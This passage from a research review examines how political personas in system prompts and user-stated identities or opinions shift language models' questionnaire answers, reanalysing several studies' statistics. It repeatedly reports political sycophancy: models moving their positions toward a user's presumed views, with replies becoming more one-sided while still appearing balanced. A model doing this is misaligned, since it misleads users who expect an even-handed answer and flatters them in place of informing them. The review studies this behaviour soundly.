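| Model B, mild prompts | 50 | 40 |

The mean is 50 for both versions. With the extreme prompts, the squared distances from the mean add up to 45² + 35² + 35² + 45² = 6,500. The prompt's part is the same sum with each score replaced by the average for its prompt, 90 or 10. This gives 4 × 40² = 6,400, or 98% of the total. The same calculation with the averages for the two models, 55 and 45, gives 4 × 5² = 100, or 2%. The interaction is zero because both models move by the same amount.

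With the mild prompts, the total is only 200, and the prompt and the model each account for 100, or 50%. Model A is 10 points to the left of model B throughout. This gap looks trivial in one case and large in the other only because the prompts changed.

The real shares on the two main axes were as follows.

| Axis | Persona | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 88.2% | 2.5% | 8.4% |
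| Society | 93.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

The persona accounted for even more of the variance on the government axis, at 95.6%, and for 91.8% on the diplomatic axis. The model accounted for less than 3% on all four axes. About 1% of the variance on each main axis was random, so a model given the same persona twice got nearly the same scores.

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona's high share of the variance is partly built into the design, since they wrote the personas to span the political range. They regard the model's low share as a real finding, arguing that a model with rigid guardrails would have raised it. But the shares add up to 100%, so personas that spread the scores widely also reduce the model's share. A rigid model would not have raised it by much either. If six models scored 90 under a left prompt and 10 under a right one, while a seventh scored 60 under both, model identity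 would account for about 1% of the variance and the interaction between model and persona for about 14%.

The size of the shifts is better evidence that no model resisted. Across the 12 personas, the models moved an average of 24 points (DeepSeek) to 33 points (Kimi K2) from their baselines, with the economic and society axes combined. The margins of error for neighbouring models overlap, so the exact order is unreliable.

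Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found almost the reverse. They gave seven models the same 70-item quiz, varying one line of the prompt across ten near-identical wordings adapted from Röttger and colleagues. Model identity accounted for 98.1% of the variance on the economic axis and wording for 0.4%. Across the five axes they report, which come from three questionnaires, model identity accounted for at least 90% of the variance and wording for at most 1.7%.

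None of the ten versions contained a persona. The rest of the prompt, which introduced an academic survey and listed the permitted answers, stayed the same. The prompts therefore varied even less than the mild prompts in the invented example, so any difference between models accounts for nearly all the variance.

The two findings are compatible because models differ without steering, but a strong persona can change their scores by much more. In another part of their study, Sakhawat and colleagues tested 26 models without steering, and their economic scores ranged from 48 to 76, a difference of 28 points. In Bućan and colleagues' experiment, the most extreme economic personas moved the average model to about 92 in one direction and 11 in the other, a difference of about 80 points.

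### Displacement and proximity

The same result can look different depending on whether it is measured by how far the models moved from the baseline or how close they came to the target. On the government axis, for example, the seven models averaged about 56 without a persona, slightly on the side of liberty. The table shows their scores with the most extreme personas.

| Persona | Target | Displacement | Final score | Distance left to target | Share of available room travelled |
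|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardline authoritarian | 0 | 49.9 | About 6 | About 6 | 49.9 / 56 = 89% |
| Radical libertarian | 100 | 29.3 | About 85 | About 15 | 29.3 / 44 = 67% |

Displacement was much larger under the authoritarian persona, but Bućan and colleagues argue that such gaps come from the models' starting positions. Models start on the left and progressive side, so a right-wing or authoritarian prompt has more room to move them, and the larger movement need not mean that they comply more readily. They add that every persona moved the models in the intended direction, and that all seven models crossed the midpoint under the authoritarian one.

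The last column of the table tests this argument. If the starting point were the whole explanation, both personas would have covered about the same share of the room available to them. With these displacements, that would require a baseline of 63, but the baseline was 56. If the authoritarian persona had covered 67% of its room, as the libertarian one did, it would have moved the models by 37 points. The starting point explains about 8 points of the 21-point gap, and the other 13 need a different explanation.

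The argument holds up well on the economic axis. The hardline right-wing persona moved models by 52.0 points across both main axes combined, and the revolutionary left-wing persona moved them by 37.8. The left-wing persona left models 7.9 points from its economic target, while the right-wing one left them 11.5 points away. Since movement on one axis cannot exceed movement on both together, the average economic baseline must lie between about 54 and 63. For any baseline in that range, each persona moved models roughly 80% of the distance from the baseline to its target. Models that start left of centre and respond equally to both prompts would be expected to shift more under the right-wing persona, as these did.

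The larger shift toward authoritarianism on the government axis may come from the wording of the personas. Each direction and strength had one persona, and the hardline authoritarian may be a clearer or more forceful character than the radical libertarian. The questionnaire may also make it easier to give consistent authoritarian answers than consistent libertarian ones. Or the models may follow authoritarian instructions more fully. Testing several authoritarian and libertarian personas that independent readers had matched for strength would help separate these explanations.

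### Where stronger prompts stopped working

A more extreme persona did not always move a model further. Five of the seven models ended up less far left on the economic axis with the revolutionary persona than with the milder one before it. Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok also moved less on the two main axes combined. Bućan and colleagues call this saturation. The smaller shifts were not due to neutral answers, which made up 1.9% of replies with the revolutionary persona and 37.9% at baseline.

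The team suggests that training may limit how extreme a model's answers become, but does not rule out the prompt or the questionnaire as the cause. The average economic score with the revolutionary persona was already about 92, which left little room for a more extreme score. A revolutionary who wants to abolish private ownership might also reject a proposal to regulate private companies, and the questionnaire could count this more radical answer as a move to the right.

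They also treat saturation as evidence against sycophancy, since a model that only mirrored its prompt should keep shifting its views as the prompt becomes more extreme. This is a weak test, because the persona explicitly specifies which view the model should take.

The baseline rate of neutral answers also affects displacement. Without a persona, Qwen chose the neutral option 82% of the time and Gemini only 6%. Much of Qwen's displacement must therefore have come from neutral answers that shifted to one side, while Gemini's came mostly from changes to answers that already took a side. Qwen's average displacement was 33 points and Gemini's 26, but the difference doesn't show that Qwen's political answers are easier to reverse. Counting how often a persona turned agreement into disagreement would give a fairer comparison.

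The models also shifted in more similar ways as the personas became more extreme. For each pair of models, the team ranked the 70 statements by how much each model's answer had shifted and correlated the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46 with the moderate personas and between 0.66 and 0.81 with the most extreme ones. With the hardline authoritarian persona, all seven models shifted in the same direction on about three quarters of the statements.

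A forceful persona leaves little doubt about how its holder would respond to most statements, so models that start with similar answers and follow the same persona will change the same answers, however each one works internally. These matching changes are therefore not necessarily a sign that the models share an internal representation of politics, though researchers have found political directions inside some models.

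### Positions that cut across the usual left and right

The 12 personas each specify a position on one axis. In two smaller experiments, the team used personas that combined positions on two axes, such as left-wing economics with authoritarian government. Four personas of 200–220 words covered the possible pairings of the two ends of the economic axis with the two ends of the government axis, and another four did the same for the economic and society axes. Each model answered the questionnaire five times per persona.

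The team connected each model's four average positions and calculated the share of the square they enclosed. A model that stopped 20 points short of every side would enclose 60 × 60 = 3,600 of the 10,000 units, or 36%. The results fell into two groups.

| Model | Economic and government axes | Economic and society axes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 38.7% | 32.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.9% | 32.9% |
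| GPT-5 | 33.6% | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 30.9% | 25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.3% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 | 14.5% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Area exaggerates the difference between models somewhat, because stopping 32 points short of every side instead of 20 reduces the area covered from 36% to 13%. Even so, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed much closer to their unsteered positions than the other four models did. The choice of model therefore matters more for combined positions than the 1–3% of variance it explained in the main experiment suggests. Claude, for example, moved about as far as Grok with the single-axis personas but much less with the combined ones.

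Most models also came closer to familiar ideological combinations than to unfamiliar ones. On the economic and government axes, six of the seven got 2.7–11.4 points closer to left-libertarian and right-authoritarian targets than to left-authoritarian and right-libertarian ones, while Grok showed no real difference. On the economic and society axes, all seven got 5.8–12.9 points closer to the progressive left and traditional right than to the opposite pairings. The right-authoritarian persona specified only economics and government, but it also moved every model into the traditional half of the society axis, with scores between 20 and 39.

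Bućan and colleagues give two possible reasons. The models may treat political positions as bundles, so that asking for one also produces others. Or the questionnaire itself may link the axes, because some statements count towards more than one, which would leave some corners out of reach whatever the answers. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Debevc and colleagues used a different questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, and also found authoritarian-left positions relatively difficult to elicit. In their reconstruction of the test, no proposition counts towards both axes, so shared scoring can't be the reason. This makes it more likely that the models contribute to the difficulty. The researchers don't identify the mechanism, but personas may be harder for models to follow when they combine views that seldom appear together in training text.

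### Checks on the main result

Long personas might move a model simply by adding text. To test this, Bućan and colleagues wrote a 228-word persona with no political content, called the Reflective Inquirer, and gave it to DeepSeek. It moved the model 3.94 points from its baseline, compared with an average of 37.78 points for the four most extreme political personas, so the political content caused most of the movement. The smaller shift is still not negligible, and it fits with the earlier finding that irrelevant encyclopedia paragraphs can slightly shift small models.

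The control covered only DeepSeek, the model that moved least overall, and a single neutral text. Two other checks also used only DeepSeek. With the randomness setting reduced from 0.7 to 0.1, the hardline authoritarian persona moved it 41.2 points instead of 45.8. When the team explicitly allowed it to refuse, it refused in 5 of 420 replies. None of this suggests a fault in the main result, but a more cautious model such as Claude might have refused more often if given the option.

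The forced choice is a more serious limitation, because the models' written answers might shift less than their scores. The experiment also used only English and one version of each persona. Rewording the personas is unlikely to eliminate the large effects, but it could eliminate smaller ones, such as the drop between the second and third left-wing personas.

### Short personas in the user prompt

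Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 very short personas. The personas came from PersonaHub, a collection of machine-written descriptions of imaginary people. The team's follow-up, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), added three models with 70 billion parameters or more.

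A typical persona is "a Brazilian parent who advocates for shows with strong female protagonists". In a second round, the team added a political label, making this "a right leaning authoritarian Brazilian parent" or "a left leaning libertarian Brazilian parent". Software restricted the models to the test's four answers, so they could not refuse.

Bućan and colleagues describe this work as the closest to their own, but the follow-up's template puts the persona in the user prompt. The message contains instructions, then the statement from the test, then a line telling the model to answer from the persona's perspective, followed only by the word "Output:". The experiment therefore shows the effect a persona can have in a user message, right next to the answer, and is not evidence about system prompts. The 2024 paper does not include its template.

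Without a label, most personas landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, but their positions varied with occupation and interests. Those in business tended to land further right and those connected with history further left. To measure a model's range, the team divided the compass into a grid and counted the squares that at least one persona reached. The small models covered 14–35% of the grid and the large ones 37–49%. In the two families with both sizes, coverage rose from 35% to 49% for Llama 3.1 and from 14% to 37% for Qwen 2.5.

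Coverage is a poor measure of the typical persona, however, because a single unusual one among 200,000 is enough to fill a square. Personas' average distance from the centre of their model's distribution rose with model size in Qwen, from 0.76 to 1.28, but fell slightly in Llama, from 1.52 to 1.45. The larger Llama covered more of the map because a minority of its personas lay near the edges.

The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction. On the social axis, it moved the large models about 7 points on the 20-point scale, compared with 1.4 to 3.7 points for the small ones. On the economic axis, the two sizes of Llama 3.1 moved almost equally, by 4.5 and 4.7 points, while the small Qwen model moved 1.6 points and the large one 5.6. The team warns against generalizing about model size from these results, since it compared only a few model families and developers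 may train their large and small models differently. Larger models also weren't consistently more stable when the team reworded the instructions.

The left-libertarian label moved models less, by at most 2.4 points on the social axis. This is partly because, as Bućan and colleagues describe, most personas already began in that quadrant. The team also tested 100 personas on GPT-5.1, and the right-authoritarian label again produced the larger shift.

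The left-libertarian label moved three of the four small models to the right on the economic axis instead of to the left. One possible reason is the word "libertarian", which in American politics usually refers to supporters of free markets. A small model might give that word more weight than "left leaning". All seven models became more libertarian on the social axis, as expected under this explanation.

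But the same models showed no backfire in the team's first paper. The table shows the average economic shift that the left-libertarian label caused. Negative numbers are shifts to the left, the intended direction.

| Model | 2024 paper | Revised follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.18 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.16 | −0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.83 |
| Zephyr 7B | −1.99 | +1.12 |

The direction of the shift changed for every model between the two papers. The label's wording changed from "left libertarian" to "left leaning libertarian", but something else in the set-up must also have changed, because Qwen's personas with no label spread out only half as far in the follow-up as in the first paper. With 200,000 personas, these averages have very little random error, but they apply to only one exact prompt. The backfire shows that a short label can fail badly in a small model,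 but it doesn't show that small models reliably resist moving left.

### Why the two system-prompt studies disagree

Bućan and colleagues found that a system prompt could move a model to almost any position on a single axis, while Bianchi and colleagues called system prompts largely ineffective. Their experiments differed in several ways.

| | Bućan and colleagues | Bianchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
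| Length of system prompt | 70–250 words | One sentence, or about 100 words with nine added positions |
| Wording | A worldview addressed to "you", at three strengths | "Left" or "right", with or without short positions on specific issues |
| Models | Seven commercial models | Eight small local models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano |
| Answer scale | Five options, including neutral | Yes or No |
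| Comparison | With a persona and without | Left-wing prompt and right-wing prompt |
| Examples in the user prompt | None | Four non-political questions with random answers |

What a prompt covers may matter more than its length, which is unlikely to explain the difference. The nine positions brought Bianchi and colleagues' second system prompt to about 100 words, within the range of the longer personas, but hardly changed the results. Those positions dealt with particular issues such as gun control and the death penalty, and most had no direct bearing on questions about economic freedom. A persona that explains why private wealth is theft gives a model a principle it can apply to taxes, rents or tariffs. Bućan and colleagues' personas were also more extreme than an ordinary "left" or "right" implies.

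The scoring is unlikely to be the main cause either, since the average probability of "Yes" shifted even less than the count. Comparing left with right should also have produced larger numbers than comparing either with a baseline, because it adds the two shifts together. The neutral option could explain part of the gap, since some of the shift in the larger study came from models switching away from neutral answers.

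The choice of models explains much of the difference between the studies' results. Their models overlap most closely in the GPT-5 family, where the results agree: GPT-5 shifted in one study, and its mini and nano versions shifted in the other. Most of the evidence that system prompts fail came from small local models, but small models can shift too. In the follow-up by Bernardelle and colleagues, the right-authoritarian and left-libertarian labels produced a gap of more than five points on the economic axis for Llama 3.1 8B, which had barely responded to Bianchi and colleagues' role instruction. The label was shorter than that instruction, but it was in the user prompt, just before the answer, with no unrelated examples in between.

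Those unrelated examples are the remaining difference that could matter a great deal, because they may have weakened the role's effect. Nobody has tested this directly. GPT-4.1 would be a good model for the test because it has a separate system role and is not a small local model, yet it hardly shifted ideologically in Bianchi and colleagues' experiments. If a long persona shifted it, and adding the four examples then weakened the effect, the examples would explain at least part of the disagreement.

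## Moving the same information between prompts, and setting the prompts against each other

Neither Bianchi and colleagues nor Bućan and colleagues put the same text in both prompts. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) moved information about the user from one prompt to the other and concluded that it has more influence in the system prompt, but they also changed its wording. Fu, Meng and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of position in a small control experiment in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, where they moved political text between prompts without rewriting it.

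### A description of the user in either prompt

Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models released in 2024, a larger and a smaller one from each of three companies. They described the user as having one of 50 identities, based on the types of personal data that European privacy law treats as especially sensitive. Nine of the identities are political, including socialist, nationalist and conservative. The rest cover race, religion, union membership, health, gender and sexuality.

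For each identity, the model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups. For example, it described centrists to a socialist, to a nationalist and to a Buddhist. This produced 2,500 descriptions per model for each placement. A classifier, a small language model trained to label the tone of short texts, then scored how negative each description was.

The team wanted to know how much the tone depended on the reader. For each group described, they took the most negative score across the 50 audiences and subtracted the least negative one. In symbols, the range for group j is max s(i, j) − min s(i, j), where s(i, j) is the negativity of the description of j written for audience i. The bias score is the average range over all the groups. With two groups and three audiences, the calculation might look like this (the numbers are invented):

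| Identity placed in | Group described | For a socialist | For a nationalist | For a Buddhist | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Centrists | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| System prompt | Union leaders | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| User prompt | Centrists | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| User prompt | Union leaders | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average range is 0.50 for the system prompt and 0.10 for the user prompt, a difference of 0.40. A positive difference means the tone depended more on the audience when the identity was in the system prompt. The actual differences were smaller and varied widely between models.

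| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |

The difference was greater in the larger model from each company. The team writes that system prompts produced more bias in every model, but GPT-4o mini is an exception. When the prompts hinted at the identity through tastes, habits and values instead of naming it, the differences were smaller for both Claude models (0.109 and 0.166) and close to zero for both Gemini models (−0.041 and 0.042).

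Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions of centrists illustrate the largest difference. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model wrote that centrists "maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality". For a nationalist, it wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation's values. When the user prompt gave the same identities, the model wrote nearly the same neutral description for both users, calling centrists people who take ideas from the left and the right.

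These two attacks on centrists come from opposite political directions, but a tone classifier would give both a high score for negativity. The bias score therefore can't distinguish a model that has moved left from one that has moved right, and it doesn't measure opinions on policy. It also depends on the two most extreme audiences out of 50, so one hostile description is enough to produce a wide range. Unusually warm descriptions would widen the range too, so a wide range doesn't mean the descriptions were more negative on average.

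### The wording changed with the placement

The system-prompt version told the model "You are talking to" a socialist, for example, and instructed it to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". The user-prompt version contained only the statement "I am a socialist", with no instruction about how to use it, and the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant".

That instruction could account for most of the difference. A model told to stay true to a socialist identity is arguably following instructions when it describes centrists as a socialist would. Some models, mainly Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, also adopted the identity themselves, beginning their replies with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition". Neumann and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow instructions, but the phrase "this identity" is ambiguous enough that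 a person might also read it as a request for role-play.

The instruction would also explain why the larger models showed a greater difference. If they follow instructions more closely, they would adapt more to the identity when told to, wherever the instruction appeared. The team's explanation, that larger models give more weight to system prompts, also fits the same results.

The change from "You are talking to" to "I am" is a less likely cause. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models gave in to users' wrong answers to factual questions more often when those answers were introduced with "I believe" than with "They believe". If political identities work similarly, the first-person wording should have strengthened the user version and narrowed the difference. A plain statement in the user prompt can have a large effect, as Törnberg and Schimmel found with a conservative preamble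 that contained no instruction to adapt.

In a second task, Neumann and colleagues used the same prompts and had the models rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as allocating a donated organ. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of cases that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. With the user identified as Black in the system prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the organ cases A, C, B, D and wrote in an imitation of Black American speech. With the same identity in the user prompt, it ranked them A, B, C, D and wrote in its usual style. Only B and C changed places, so five of the six pairs agree and τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

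In five of the six models, naming the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the no-identity baseline than naming it in the user prompt did, though the team describes the two deviations as similar in size. When the prompts only hinted at the identity, the larger models showed the opposite pattern. In every model, the rankings also differed between the two placements. But rewording a prompt without moving it might also change the rankings, and the team did not measure how much, so these differences can't be attributed to placement.

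Adding two conditions would fix the main problem. One would put the plain statement in the system prompt, and the other would put the statement with its instruction in the user prompt. Nobody seems to have run this version of the experiment. Outside politics, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed in *Position, Role or Label?*. In some tasks, models followed an instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in a labelled user message. The system prompt's advantage might therefore not hold if the wording were matched.

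### A user's identity and a user's opinion

Fu and colleagues measured models' opinions on policy from free-form answers. GPT-4.1 wrote 450 questions about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, and a short news item for each, with evidence for both sides. In one item, a city raises its minimum wage, after which low-paid workers earn 20% more and 12% of small businesses move elsewhere. Each model wrote an opinion of up to 200 words on the item, and three judge models rated the opinion from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The shift is the average of the three ratings minus the score the model received when given only the news item.

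Thirteen models received a user's identity in the system prompt and a user's opinion in the user prompt, separately and together. The identity was a paragraph about one of the Pew Research Center's nine groups of American voters, presented as the user's background. The opinion was a first-person argument about the news item, with no clue to who had written it.

The paragraphs describing the identity, which the team calls a label, contain much more than a name. The one for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" gives the group's age, race and religion, and states that its members strongly support Donald Trump and prefer military strength to diplomacy. When the question is about military spending, the paragraph already gives the user's probable view, so the model doesn't need to infer it from a stereotype.

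Both signals shifted most models, but to very different degrees. The table gives each model's average shift under right-leaning text minus its average shift under left-leaning text, so a larger number means the model followed the signal more.

| Model | Identity | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across the 13 models, the two rankings correlated at −0.76, so models that moved most with the identity tended to move least with the opinion. Kimi K2.5 would appear resistant in a sycophancy test that used only stated opinions, although it followed the identity more than any other model.

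Kimi's negative score means that it moved away from the user's opinion. Its replies leaned further left when the user argued for the right-leaning side, and further right when the user argued for the left-leaning side. The prompt asked for "analysis and commentary", so the model may have treated the argument as something to rebut. But when the prompt combined a right-leaning opinion with an identity, Kimi shifted to the right by as much as 9.3 points.

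The sizes of these shifts are less certain than their directions. In an example that Fu and colleagues publish in full, Llama 3.3 70B responds to a conservative user's complaint about air-quality rules by expressing concern for small businesses and suggesting "a more balanced approach" that considers both the environment and the local economy. The judges gave this mild reply an average score of +8.5, in the band for text that explicitly prioritises right-leaning values. On a sample of 100 replies, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings, which is enough to detect a general lean but leaves plenty of room for error on a single reply. Two of the three judges were also among the 13 models tested.

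### When the user gives both

When given both the identity and the opinion, models shifted by an average of 3.8 to 7.1 points, ignoring direction. The shifts from each signal alone add up to 6.6 to 10.5 points. Fu and colleagues conclude that once one signal has moved a model, the other adds little.

Part of this shortfall arises because the sum ignores direction. Suppose an identity alone moves a reply 6 points to the right and an opinion alone moves it 4 points to the left. If the effects simply add, together they move the reply 2 points to the right, but the sum of their sizes is 10. Conflicting signals therefore fall short of that sum even when neither weakens the other. When the identity and the opinion agreed, the combined shift was 5.4 to 6.4 points, still below the sum of the separate shifts, so conflicting directions can't explain the whole shortfall. Limited room at the ends of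 the scale may also contribute.

The opinion-only condition used arguments with no hint of the writer's identity, but for the combined condition the team had GPT-4.1 write new arguments in the voice of each voter group. The combined condition therefore doesn't test the same two signals that were tested separately.

Some of the new arguments may not even support the intended side. The team prints one about parental leave, meant as a right-leaning opinion from a member of the "Outsider Left". The speaker mentions that 48% of parents arranged leave with their employers, as a right-leaning argument might, but then complains that this depends on luck and calls for paid leave to be "a right, not a favor". Most readers would call that left-wing. One example doesn't show how common the problem is, but it makes the most striking result in this condition harder to interpret. When a "Committed Conservative"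 gave a supposedly left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.9 and 6.8 points to the right. The identity may have outweighed the opinion, or the opinion may not have been very left-leaning. The judges also agreed less here than in the other conditions, and Fu and colleagues advise caution about the exact numbers.

As with Bućan and colleagues' personas, a more extreme identity did not always produce a larger shift. Six of the 13 models shifted 1.2 to 4.0 points less to the right for Faith and Flag Conservatives than for the less extreme Committed Conservatives. In the replies that the team read, the affected models had become more detached and described how the news item would appeal to the group instead of adopting the group's point of view.

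The judges also marked whether each reply was one-sided. With the news item alone, 18% treated one position as the only defensible one. This rose to 30% with an identity, 38% with an opinion and 49% with both. Across the same conditions, the share that left out one side's facts rose from 9% to 20%, 28% and 39%. An identity could therefore change a model's position while the reply still looked fairly balanced. Users who had mentioned their background but not their opinion might not notice that the answer had changed.

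### Swapping the placement without changing the text

The identity was always in the system prompt and the opinion always in the user prompt, so the models may have differed because of placement. Kimi K2.5 might follow whatever is in the system prompt, and Llama 3.3 70B whatever is in the user prompt. Fu and colleagues tested this with 30 news items by moving the text without changing its wording. For Qwen3 32B, which responds more to identity, they moved the identity paragraph to the user prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, which responds more to opinion, they moved the opinion to the system prompt.

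For each placement, the table shows the p-value, which is the probability of a shift at least as large as the one observed if the text had no effect.

| Model | Text moved | In the system prompt | In the user prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Identity | 0.00006 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Opinion | 0.00002 | 0.000006 |

Moving the text to the other prompt did not remove the effect, so placement can't be the only reason that Qwen followed the identity and Llama followed the opinion.

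Fu and colleagues do not publish the shift in points for this experiment, though they acknowledge that placement "may still modulate effect size". Readers cannot work out the size from the p-values, which come from a sign-flip test. The test compares the average shift with the averages that would result if each item's shift had been equally likely to go left or right, so multiplying all 30 shifts by four would leave the p-value the same. An identity could move a model by 6 points from the system prompt and 1.5 from the user prompt, and both results could be equally significant.

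The test also compares each placement with the baseline, not with the other placement. To compare the placements directly, the team would need to subtract one shift from the other for each news item and report the average difference with its margin of error. The study cost about $175 in API fees, so repeating the swap on all 450 items with more models would be affordable.

The swap also leaves out the most informative cases, because the team moved only the signal that each model already followed. Qwen barely responded to an opinion in the user prompt, with a score of 1.1, and Llama responded much less to an identity in the system prompt than to an opinion in the user prompt. If Qwen started to follow the opinion once it was in the system prompt, placement would explain at least part of the contrast between the two signals. The experiment also left out Kimi K2.5, which had the most extreme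 contrast.

Even so, the Qwen half of the swap is unusually well controlled. The identity paragraph came directly before the news item in both versions, at the end of the system prompt in one and at the start of the user prompt in the other, so little changed except the marker in front of it. The Llama half is less well controlled because the opinion came before the news item in the system prompt but after it in the user prompt.

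When the wording was held constant, political text about or from the user shifted a model whether it was in the system prompt or the user prompt. This is consistent with Neumann and colleagues' results, which also showed some effect from both placements, but it doesn't support the idea that the system prompt has a large advantage. The difference of 0.335 they found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet combines the effect of placement with that of an instruction, and neither study shows how much of it comes from each. A moderate advantage for either prompt is still possible, and it could differ between models.

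### A persona set against the user

Fu and colleagues also tested what happens when the developer and the user push a model toward different political positions. They gave five of the models a political persona in the system prompt, using the Pew paragraphs for Outsider Left, the centrist Stressed Sideliners, or Faith and Flag Conservatives. They repeated the experiment with the user's identity, the user's opinion, both or neither. The table shows how much of the variance in the models' positions each factor explained.

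| Model | Persona | User's identity | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.9% | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.7% | 13.1% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 11.2% | 14.5% | 6.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 11.2% | 12.3% | 6.6% |

The persona explained more than the user's opinion did in all five models, and more than the user's identity did in three. But it explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user moved a model. The following invented scores show how both results can be true.

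| Persona | News item alone | With a conservative opinion | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | +1 | 3 |
| Left-wing | −6 | −3 | 3 |
| Right-wing | +4 | +7 | 3 |

If the two effects were independent, a persona could move the model's starting point by up to 10 points, and the user's opinion would still add 3 points each time. The real results were close to this pattern, with combinations of a particular persona and a particular user signal explaining at most 4.2% of the variance in position beyond their separate effects. A developer who gives a chatbot a centrist persona might therefore change where its answers start without making it less sycophantic.

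A share of 1.3% doesn't rule out a small protective effect. If the sizes of the shifts had a standard deviation of 3 points, and half the replies came from a model with a persona and half from one without, that share would correspond to an average difference of about 0.7 points, which would be small compared with the shifts in the experiment.

The persona's share of 11–25% is not directly comparable with the 88–96% that Bućan and colleagues found, because the percentages are shares of different totals. Bućan and colleagues analysed one score per axis, which averages out most of the differences between statements. Fu and colleagues analysed each reply separately, so the differences between 450 news items stayed in the total. These unexplained differences made up 58–66% of the variance and reduced every other share. The personas in Fu and colleagues' study were also less extreme, and one of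 the three was centrist.

The persona's advantage over the user's opinion doesn't establish that system prompts outrank user prompts either. The persona was an instruction about who to be, while the opinion was only information about what the user thought, so form and placement again changed together. The user's identity and the persona were both in the system prompt, so comparing their effects doesn't compare the two prompts. A test of priority would need a user prompt with an instruction as direct as the persona, such as a request to answer as a conservative when the system prompt has asked for a socialist.

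## Experiments on what users reveal about themselves

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics don't tell it which side to take, but they may mention a party, use one side's vocabulary, build an assumption into the question or argue with the first answer. Any of these can shift the reply, though the shift isn't always a change in the model's position and isn't always sycophancy.

### Naming a party or an ideology

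*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) compared telling a model who the user is with telling it who to be. Models answered "Agree", "Disagree" or "Neutral" to 418 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat questionnaires for eleven German elections. Each answer scores 1 if it matches a party's answer, 0.5 if it is one step away and 0 if it is the opposite. The model's alignment with that party is its average score, expressed as a percentage.

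The team then added a short biography of one of six parliamentary leaders, with the politician's name, party, gender, year of birth and education. One version began "Hello, I am" and the other "You are". The team expected the model to adapt partly to an "I am" biography and completely to a "You are" biography. The table shows how many percentage points each version changed ChatGPT-3.5's alignment with the politician's own party. The team prints these results only for ChatGPT-3.5.

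| Politician's party | Alignment with no biography | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.8% | +10.3 | +6.6 |
| Greens | 63.5% | +9.5 | +6.5 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6% | +4.7 | +5.1 |
| FDP (economic liberals) | 53.3% | +8.7 | +7.7 |
| CDU/CSU (conservatives) | 54.7% | +8.7 | +13.1 |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3% | +11.3 | +12.7 |

The average change was 8.9 points for "I am" and 8.6 for "You are", and Batzner and colleagues report no notable difference. But "I am" had the larger effect for the Left and the Greens, and "You are" for the CDU/CSU and the AfD. The largest gap, 4.4 points for the CDU/CSU, is too big to be random, since scores varied by only about one point between runs.

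The model's answers shifted a lot, but neither wording made it reproduce the politician's positions faithfully. When ChatGPT-3.5 was told "You are Alice Weidel" (the AfD's leader), its answers scored 56% agreement with the AfD but 64% with each of the CDU/CSU and the FDP.

Batzner and colleagues argue that "personalisation" describes these shifts better than "sycophancy". Sycophancy implies flattery, and a questionnaire can't measure whether a model intends to flatter or whether users feel flattered. The "You are" prompts, which give the model no user opinion to please, produced similar results, which also suggests a general tendency to adapt to context. The objection to the word is fair, but many researchers define sycophancy by behaviour alone, as a shift towards the user's presumed view, and the "I am" result meets that definition. The "I am" and "You are" shifts could also have different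 causes, even if they are equal in size. Since few users are party leaders, the model may have treated "I am Friedrich Merz" as the start of a role-play.

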